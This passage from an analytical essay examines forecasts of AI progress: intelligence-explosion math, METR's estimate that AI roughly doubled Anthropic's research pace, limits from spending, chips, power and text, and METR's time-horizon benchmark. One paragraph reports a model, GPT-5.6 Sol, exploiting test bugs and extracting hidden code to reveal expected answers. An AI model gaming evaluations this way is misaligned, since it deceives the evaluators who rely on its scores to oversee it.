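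Suppose *d* is 0.5. Then *E* is 0.9 if *m × n* is 0.4, and 1.1 if *m × n* is 0.6. Suppose also that efficiency starts by growing threefold a year in both cases, so the first tenfold gain takes 2.1 years. Each later tenfold gain takes 10^(1 − E) times as long as the one before it, which is 1.26 times as long when *E* is 0.9 and 0.79 times as long when *E* is 1.1.

| E | First tenfold gain | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
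|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 years | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.1 years | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 years | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The five gains take 17.5 years below the threshold and seven years above it. With *E* at 1.1, the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many tenfold gains would fit into about ten years. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this kind of growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time.

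No physical process would follow the formula that far. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also by Ord, shows that such growth is impossible unless the time each pass round the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. In the example, the eleventh tenfold gain would take 11 weeks, and a developer needs time to train and test a model before it can help to design the next. Ord describes an intermediate possibility, in which growth is faster than exponential but does not become infinite in a finite time, and this would still be dramatic enough for most practical purposes.

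*E* can also fall along the way. Suppose training has two stages, each taking half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If that stage needed a tenth of the compute, the total would fall by 45 percent, and if it needed none, the total would fall by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and less where they take many, such as redesigning the model. They therefore think temporary "growth spurts" are likely. A spurt could end because the models lack research judgement, or because there isn't enough good data or compute for experiments. AI could also become much better at improving AI while its usefulness for other work rises slowly.

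### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, because ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. The historical evidence supports him. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from farming to semiconductors, *d* is well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research. Studies of software and AI methods also find that *d* is below 1. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* adds that Garicano and Imas fitted a model of self-improving AI and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find too.

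However, these findings concern only *d*. Past industries had little or nothing corresponding to *m × n*, because better crops did not breed the next generation of crops and better chips helped their designers only somewhat. The history of research productivity shows how much AI would have to contribute, and the forecast depends on whether it can contribute that much.

In the limiting case, a developer's models do all of its research, so doubling efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. *The AI explosion might never happen* gives the condition for an explosion in this case as *r* > 1, where efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of accumulated research effort. According to Cunningham and colleagues, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of *r*.

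The estimates they list allow a rough calculation. Suppose that research staff grow 2.5-fold a year, that research compute grows 3.3-fold, and that staff account for a third of the cost. Weighted by cost, research effort then grows about threefold a year. If algorithmic progress is also threefold a year, *r* is 1, exactly at the threshold. At 2.5-fold *r* is 0.8, at sixfold it is 1.6 and at tenfold it is 2.1. The disagreement over past algorithmic progress is therefore also a disagreement about whether fully automated research would run away. (The calculation ignores any shortage of compute for experiments, which would favour the lower values.)

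A loop below the threshold could still produce a large jump. Patel expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop. If *r* is 0.8, a 50-fold rise in accumulated effort multiplies efficiency by 23. Progress would then slow, but the developer would already have gained more than it could from a tenfold increase in spending.

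### Two estimates of today's loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. They find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual increase has been around 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents.

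By this estimate, AI contributes about 60 percent of what it would need to contribute to cross the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and stress that the 9 percent has been rising, so their model doesn't rule out crossing the threshold soon. The estimate also depends on what engineers say about their own productivity, which they may misjudge.

Naam is much more pessimistic about the loop. He calculates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He supports this with OpenAI's records of tasks its researchers gave to models. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86 percent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they completed tasks of about 15 minutes 80 percent of the time, and they did no better in July than on average.

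He finds a similar limit at Anthropic, where AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of research tasks but completes none entirely on its own. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, but cautioned that its own models had made the ratings.

Naam presents good evidence against the claim that AI can already run a laboratory. That evidence is less useful for measuring the loop, because *n* depends on how much AI speeds up research with people in charge. A model that needs a correction every 15 minutes may still save them most of a day's work. The flat success rate at OpenAI is also ambiguous, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they gave better models harder tasks of the same length, the rate could stay flat while the models improved.

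Fitting a curve to estimate the strength of the loop has a more basic problem. The analyst has to divide a change in the pace of progress by the change in capability that caused it, and in September Naam saw no sign that the pace had changed. A fit to data with no visible acceleration will almost automatically give a low estimate of the loop's strength, even if progress has accelerated recently or in models that companies haven't released. Naam says he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

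### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supplied some of the missing data. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal records of compute, staffing, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

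Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI). On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is much harder to see in released models alone, which would explain why Naam didn't find it.

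The central estimate is less secure than its interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

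If compute growth doesn't speed up, a modest increase in the overall pace of capability gains requires methods to improve much faster. Suppose that effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year, as in Ord's figures, and that capability rises with its logarithm. If the pace becomes 1.9 times as fast while compute still grows fourfold a year, methods have to improve 28-fold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, better methods would match a tenfold increase in spending in about eight months. If the pace becomes only 1.4 times as fast, methods have to improve eightfold a year, and matching the same increase would take 13 months. These figures are illustrations, because Anthropic's own compute may have grown at a different rate.

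METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Its evidence included employees' self-reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

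A 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of their work, and the other half is waiting for experiments, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. Employees may also overestimate their gains. Counts of code don't depend on employees' estimates, but they don't measure the code's quality. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

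Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove private information from the report, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says the redactions protect commercial secrets and avoid giving other developers a roadmap. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

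Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in August, the company described AI as speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

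Even a confirmed doubling would not show that the loop sustains itself, because that condition assumes constant staff and compute, and Anthropic was expanding both. With *E* at 0.9, progress can still speed up for years if the developer keeps adding resources faster than ideas get harder to find. METR's report is strong evidence that *n* is no longer negligible, and it makes Naam's estimate of 10 to 20 percent harder to defend. Determining whether *E* has passed 1 would require the figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish, including how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

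Spending on AI research assistants is especially important when separating the effects of better methods from those of more spending. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* cites critics who object that Anthropic's gains seem to come from compute spending that is growing even faster than its capabilities. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also buy compute for experiments and for running its models as research assistants. The methods these assistants find would look like algorithmic progress on a chart of capability against training compute, even though the company had spent money on inference compute to find them.

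## How long money, chips, power and data can keep growing

The scaling laws describe how a tenfold increase in compute affects a model, but obtaining that compute takes money, chips and electricity. Pretraining also needs more text. None of these inputs can keep growing for long at the rate training compute has grown. People disagree about how much growth is left and which input will run short first.

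### Spending and the cash behind it

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company) build much of the capacity on which AI runs. They spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole. Most of this money goes on chips and data centres, though it also pays for ordinary cloud computing.

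Fitzgerald adds that the quarter's spending was 84 percent of what the four spent in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. Annual spending has therefore nearly tripled in two years, growing about 1.7-fold a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 4.3 years, whereas training compute has been growing tenfold every 15 to 20 months. Better chips account for part of the difference. Developers have probably also given their largest training runs a growing share of the available chips, and that share can't grow indefinitely.

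The four companies have almost reached the limit of what they can pay for out of their own earnings. The Turkish financial site hisse.net compares their capital spending with the cash from their operations in *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Capital spending rose from $257 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $497 billion in the same months of 2026, while cash from operations rose from $402 billion to $498 billion. Alphabet and Meta, which had spent over $66 billion on share buybacks in the 2025 period, spent nothing on them in the same months of 2026.

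Spending rose 93 percent while operating cash rose 24 percent. If the companies could spend only their operating cash, and that cash kept growing 24 percent a year, spending would take almost 11 years to grow tenfold. To keep up the recent pace, they need to borrow, sell shares or earn much more from AI.

So far the big tech companies can borrow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that, together with Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash. Outside money would then cover only a seventh of the total. But shareholders are nervous. The companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their third-quarter results, according to Financial Times figures relayed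 in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

Whether investors keep paying depends on what AI earns. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI companies' revenue is rising historically fast, though their compute costs are rising too. Amazon's cloud business grew 39 percent in a year, to $46 billion a quarter. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that publishes an expert assessment every five years. Its November 2026 report, however, says that "AI is not yet paying its way" because the investment does not yet show up in economic statistics or company returns (reported in Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026).

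Both findings can be right, because rapid growth makes even good investments look bad at first. Suppose a data centre costs $100 and earns $30 a year for five years, starting the year after construction, for a total of $150. A company that doubles its construction every year still takes in only $29 for every $100 it spends that year. A company whose data centres never pay for themselves would also show a large gap, so we can't tell from current cash flow whether the spending is justified. The gap does show how much the companies depend on lenders and shareholders who believe the spending is justified.

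### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of chips

If chips keep improving, the same money buys more compute each year. Tim Dettmers thinks this source of growth is nearly exhausted. He is a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods that let models run with less memory. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) starts from the physical fact that a chip has to move data as well as calculate with it.

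Smaller transistors make calculation much more efficient, but moving data improves more slowly because it depends on distance. A larger memory takes up more space, so its contents are on average further from the circuits that need them and take longer to reach. Chip designers now give almost all of a chip's area to memory. They could easily add more arithmetic units, but these would mostly be idle because data wouldn't reach them fast enough.

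Dettmers says the performance per dollar of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added features that each help only once: special units for the multiplications that neural networks use, faster memory, and less precise numbers, going from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. There is little room to go below 4 bits. He expects gains from better ways of connecting chips in racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

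He concludes that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remain. In his view, exponentially better GPUs used to cancel out the exponential cost of scaling, so developers got steady progress for steadily rising budgets. Without better GPUs, budgets have to grow exponentially, which soon becomes physically infeasible.

This last step is weaker than the argument about memory. Chips improved by roughly a third a year when Moore's law was in its prime, while training compute has grown at least fourfold a year. Most of that growth must have come from buying more chips and running them for longer. If chips have been improving by a third a year and then stop, fourfold growth becomes threefold, and the next tenfold increase takes 25 months instead of 20. The loss could be larger, because AI chips improved faster than Moore's law while the one-off features were arriving. If their performance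 had been doubling every year, the tenfold increase would take 40 months. In neither case would scaling end within two years, unless money or power also ran out.

Dettmers also gives an economic reason why the money might run out. If better methods improve models more than scaling does, the enormous amounts of hardware that companies bought will become a liability. He points to the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which he says reached frontier performance with few resources. Better software for running open models, or a shift to other makers' chips, could also quickly reduce the value of existing data centres. His two years end in December 2027. In the first year, the four large companies raised their combined spending plans from about $640 billion to more than $720 billion, so investors had not yet reached his conclusion.

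Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers waste most of the computing capacity they already have. Leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' theoretical capacity, and running finished models often uses less than 10 percent. He also calls models a lagging indicator, because those available in late 2025 were built on older hardware and did not yet reflect clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

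Together AI describes the potential gain as another order of magnitude. Full use of the chips would give a factor of five, and 4-bit training would raise that to ten if it ran twice as fast as 8-bit. But no large run uses its chips perfectly. Doubling utilization to 40 percent and switching to 4-bit training would give a factor of four, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude. This would be a useful gain, but developers can make it only once.

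Low utilisation also follows partly from Dettmers' argument, because a chip's arithmetic units sit idle while it waits for data. He and Fu therefore differ mainly over how much of the waiting better software can remove. They debated this in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling*, where they came closer to agreeing that AI's impact depends on how useful people find it and how widely they adopt it. Fu's remark about lagging models is easier to test, and would be hard to defend if models trained on the newest clusters had brought no improvement by the end of 2027.

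### Electricity, factories and permits

AI data centres had a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about equal to New York State's peak demand, according to Computer Weekly's account of the 2026 AI Index, *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis counts 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expects 50 to come into service in 2027. The two sources may not count the same buildings, but AI capacity is clearly growing very fast.

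A tenfold increase from 29.6 gigawatts would bring AI's total to 296, roughly three-fifths of the United States' average consumption of about 500. At 50 additional gigawatts a year, reaching that total would take a little over five years. A second tenfold increase would bring it to almost 3,000 gigawatts, not far below the world's current average consumption of about 3,500. More efficient chips would do more calculation per gigawatt, which is one reason the dispute about chips also matters for power.

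Construction can fall behind even when companies have the money to build. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

Delays may get worse if the companies that make turbines, transformers and copper wire don't expand. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on Patel's website, considers what it would take to spend $2 trillion a year on AI. Suppliers would need to build new factories, which they pay off over decades. At their usual profit margins, building them makes sense only if demand from AI lasts 10 to 30 years. Many of these firms have low margins and have lost money in earlier booms, so they are reluctant to expand.

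One reply is that AI companies can offer suppliers more than the usual margin. Chips are usually the largest part of the cost of an AI data centre, and they earn nothing without electricity. A buyer could pay double for a transformer, or pay for the factory in advance, without adding much to the total bill. This would probably bring in more suppliers, though building a factory and training the workers would still take years.

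Money is less effective against local opposition. According to Constantin, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Developers can move to places that welcome them, and the 41 measures cover a small part of the country. A freeze on permits in Texas is more serious. SemiAnalysis calls a long freeze the biggest single risk to American construction and considers plans for 2028 less secure because of it. These limits are more likely to delay a tenfold increase than to prevent it, but a delay of two or three years is still a large error in a dated forecast.

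### The stock of text

The scaling laws assume that a developer increases training data along with model size. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of human text good enough for training, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate already allows for using the text more than once. If trends continued, they expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

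For the developer in the running example, $1 billion buys about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the prices Lohn used in 2023. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best training set size for that much compute is about 32 trillion tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this by 3.2, so the developer would need 100 trillion tokens after one increase, 320 trillion after two and 1,000 trillion after three. By the central estimate of the stock, the second increase would use all of it.

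Progress would continue for a while after text ran out, because the developer could keep the same text and use all the additional compute to train a larger model. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the first tenfold increase in compute after that point would remove 28 percent of the reducible loss instead of 34, the next 18 percent, and the one after that 10 percent. These figures extend the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to, but they suggest that a text shortage would slow progress a little at first and a lot after two or three more increases.

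In *Will scaling work*, an imagined debate between a sceptic and a believer, the sceptic describes a far larger shortage, saying that developers have 100,000 times less data than they need. The sceptic argues that better algorithms, training on images and video, and reusing the same text would each give a one-time gain, while data requirements keep growing exponentially. The believer replies that someone whose main objection is a lack of data has nearly conceded that scaling would produce AGI if there were enough data.

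The sceptic's figure of 100,000 times the data implies 10 billion times the compute, since data grows as roughly the square root of compute. A developer would run out of money and electricity long before completing those ten tenfold increases. If AGI really needs that much compute, data is not the main obstacle, but if AGI is only two or three tenfold increases in compute away, the data shortage is much smaller than the sceptic says.

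Developers can stretch their data by reusing it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as training on new text, but that further repetition helps less and less. Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by models, but Stanford HAI reports that it is still not replacing real data in pretraining.

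Synthetic data works better after pretraining, as in Dettmers' own research. His group wanted to train agents that repair software but had only 32 GPUs, and other methods required creating realistic bugs and running tests on each repair. Instead, the group picked a random function in a working program and told a model there was a bug somewhere downstream. Often there was no bug, but the model found something to improve, such as a missing check or inaccurate documentation. The group then had a model describe the change as a bug report, gave the report to a model that had not seen the change, and compared the second model's attempt with the first. If enough lines matched, both attempts became training data. Dettmers reports that after a few GPU-days of this training, a 32-billion-parameter model matched or beat the larger model that had produced the data, when both worked on the program the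 data came from.

This shows that a developer can produce a lot of useful training material without new human text, and even without checking that it is correct. It is weaker evidence that the best models can improve this way, because the smaller model was learning from a stronger one. Reinforcement learning does not need a stronger model, because a model learns from its own successes. The supply of problems then matters more than the supply of text, and problems are most plentiful in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

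### Epoch AI's forecast and the AI100 panel

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI combined these limits and estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. This is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, roughly the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power was the tightest limit, followed by chip manufacturing, especially memory and packaging. The estimate for data, including images and video, was very uncertain, ranging from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. Signals also take time to travel between chips, which sets a minimum length for each training step, but Epoch AI expected this to matter only for larger runs.

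Epoch AI based its power calculation on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts to train. A run 5,000 times as large would need 135 gigawatts with the same chips and schedule. Epoch AI reduced this by a factor of four for more efficient chips, two for 8-bit arithmetic and three for a longer run, which left about 6 gigawatts. It thought a single site might supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and a network of sites might supply 2 to 45 gigawatts.

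Dettmers' prediction would affect the first of these reductions. If chips had stopped becoming more efficient in 2024, the run would need about 23 gigawatts instead of 6. That would still be within Epoch AI's range for a network of sites, but it would cost about four times as much. So even if he is completely right about chips, the run remains physically possible if someone is willing to pay for it. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, extended existing trends and reached a similar projection of runs of around 10²⁹ FLOP on clusters costing over $100 billion.

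The AI100 panel, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, is more pessimistic about scaling. Its 12 members credit scaling with the main advances of the past five years but think it is now running into limits on data and compute. Constantin summarises these limits as a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for the largest models. The panel expects the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

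The panel and Epoch AI disagree less than these summaries suggest, because Epoch AI asked how large a training run could be, while the panel judged whether larger runs are still the best route to better AI. Longer reasoning also needs chips and electricity, so moving money from training to inference doesn't relieve the shortage of either. The panel does not predict that AI will stall. Its last takeaway, according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace holds. Training compute has continued to rise, as Stanford HAI notes, although several leading developers no longer disclose the details of their largest runs.

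### The price of three more tenfold increases

A training run costs much less than the cluster of connected chips it runs on. If the cluster lasts four years and the run takes three months, the run uses one-sixteenth of the cluster's life. A $10 billion run therefore needs a cluster worth about $160 billion, ignoring the price of electricity. The developer can use the cluster for other work afterwards, but someone has to pay for all of it at the start.

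The table assumes that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion, including the chips, which is in line with industry estimates from 2025. It also assumes that world output is $120 trillion a year and that prices and chips stay the same.

| Training run | Cluster | Cluster as share of world output | Power | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $16 billion | 0.01% | 0.3 gigawatts | 32 trillion tokens |
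| $10 billion | $160 billion | 0.13% | 3 gigawatts | 100 trillion |
| $100 billion | $1.6 trillion | 1.3% | 32 gigawatts | 320 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $16 trillion | 13% | 320 gigawatts | 1,000 trillion |

The first tenfold increase is feasible. The cluster would cost about a fifth of what the four large companies are spending in 2026, and its 3 gigawatts would fit on one very large site. The developer would probably have more trouble getting the site connected on time than raising the money. It would also have enough text, unless the true stock is near the bottom of Villalobos and colleagues' range.

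The second increase is much harder. The cluster it needs would cost more than twice the four companies' entire capital spending for 2026 and use more power than all the AI data centres in the 2026 AI Index. The text would run out at about the same point, but at first the developer would lose only a few percentage points of improvement as a result. Money and power are therefore the main limits. The developer could halve the bill for the cluster by training for six months instead of three, and it could also wait for better chips. At the pace of Moore's law, chips take about eight years to improve tenfold.

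The third increase isn't feasible without better chips, because the cluster would cost 13 percent of a year's world output, about half of what the world invests annually in buildings, machines and other capital. The run would have about as much compute as the largest one Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Epoch AI calculates that its run would need only a few gigawatts because it assumes better chips and a run that lasts most of a year.

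The text column uses 2023 prices. If $1 billion now buys three times as much compute, every figure in that column rises by a factor of 1.7, and text runs short before the second tenfold increase is complete. The table also leaves out the cost of experiments. If final runs took the same share of research spending as was reported for OpenAI in 2024, a $100 billion final run would be part of a $1 trillion research programme.

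### AGI by 2030 or a slowdown

In 2025 Benjamin Todd, who has written about AGI since 2014, argued that, given these limits, investment, compute and the number of AI researchers can probably keep growing at recent rates until 2028, and perhaps until 2032, but not much longer. Because progress depends on that growth, he concluded that either AI will reach roughly the level of AGI by about 2030, and perhaps begin to speed up its own development, or progress will probably slow. He called this a simplification and allowed for outcomes in between.

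He argued in part that companies could afford the next steps. He cited Amodei's projection that a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2 would cost about $10 billion to train. Google, Microsoft and Meta each earned $50–100 billion a year in profit, and leading AI developers' revenue was more than quadrupling annually. Spending in 2026 supports him on this point.

It also supports him on the end date. If the four companies' capital spending keeps growing 1.7-fold a year, it will reach about $7.3 trillion in early 2031, or 6 percent of today's world output and nearly a quarter of all investment worldwide. Another tenfold increase would take it to $73 trillion, or 61 percent of output, more than any economy could devote to it. Spending growth therefore has to slow in the early 2030s even if investors remain enthusiastic, and it could slow much earlier if they don't.

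But progress would continue even if spending slowed. On Ord's figures, effective compute has been growing 12-fold a year. If spending stayed flat while methods still improved threefold a year and chips by a third, effective compute would grow fourfold a year, a little over half the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. The pace would fall further if researchers found fewer new methods because they had less additional compute for experiments.

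Todd's argument doesn't settle which of the two outcomes is more likely. Someone who accepts every step can expect a slowdown if they think AGI needs ten more tenfold increases, or AGI around 2030 if they think it needs two. Either way, they should expect the chance of reaching AGI through scaling in any given year to fall if it has not arrived by the early 2030s, because each further year will bring a smaller increase in compute than the years before it.

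AI could relax some of these limits, for example by designing better chips or by earning enough to make larger investments worthwhile. But better chip designs still need factories, and new data centres still need turbines, grid connections and permits. A developer with excellent automated researchers in 2030 might improve its methods within weeks but still have to wait years for the next tenfold increase in electricity.

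## Fitting a curve to progress over time

Many forecasters plot a measure of ability against each model's release date and extend the line, without calculating spending. They don't have to guess how many chips a developer can buy or how much better methods will reduce the computing power needed, because the past trend already reflects both. But extending the line assumes that both continue at their past rates, and the supply of money, chips and electricity can't keep growing that fast for long.

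People who extrapolate AI progress this way use METR's chart most. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, called the underlying test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience, timed them, and used the geometric mean time of their successful attempts as the length of each task. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead. Each AI model tried each task about eight times.

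A model usually does worse on longer tasks. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is equivalent to

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining term, h, is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work and not how long the AI spends on it, which is usually much less.

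GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Over that period, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues extended this trend and projected a horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work, in mid-2029. Using only the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, they projected the same horizon around 2027. Neither date accounts for future changes in the trend or for differences between the test and real work, which they thought caused most of the uncertainty.

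METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with more tasks, and the doubling time turned out to depend heavily on the starting year.

| Models included | Source | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 207 days | 23 months |
| 2019 to 2025 | METR | 196 days | 21 months |
| From 2023 | METR | 131 days | 14 months |
| From 2024 | METR | 89 days | 10 months |

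The lower rows are based on fewer models. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake that had raised some recent values by up to a fifth. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for METR's plot, which is a reasonable summary of the recent pace.

By then the test was becoming too easy for the newest models. After the March correction, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. In May it estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes, so only a few tasks determine the result for a model this capable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

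Cheating made the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe a new set of results that METR published in November as evidence from public models that bears on AI research. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, so the exponential trend does not cover every kind of work METR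 now tests.

### The 50 percent bar

Gary Marcus objects that success half the time is too low a bar. Few employers would keep a programmer who failed every second assignment.

METR also publishes horizons for 80 percent success. Kwa and colleagues found that these were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. If the ratio is five, β in the formula is 0.86, and a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours completes 80 percent of tasks that take a little over three hours. The same curve puts its 99 percent horizon at less than five minutes. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

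As long as the ratios between time horizons at different success rates stay constant, requiring a higher success rate delays each milestone without changing the shape of the curve. If the horizon doubles every four months, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent delays a milestone by about nine months, and requiring 99 percent delays it by about two and a half years. Marcus's objection is therefore strong against anyone who reads the 50 percent horizon as the length of job a company can safely hand over, but weaker against the trend.

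The 50 percent figure is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of roughly the length of its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who learns which tasks a model can do will succeed more than half the time, but retrying a failed task will often not help.

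Records from inside the companies suggest that the success rate required can matter more than METR's data imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

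Results on longer tasks at OpenAI give a different impression. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The odds of success roughly tripled in both groups. With METR's value of β, that would mean the horizon doubled about every four months. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over, so neither trend is secure. Still, a forecaster who follows only one success rate could miss fast or slow progress at another.

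### The same progress on two scales

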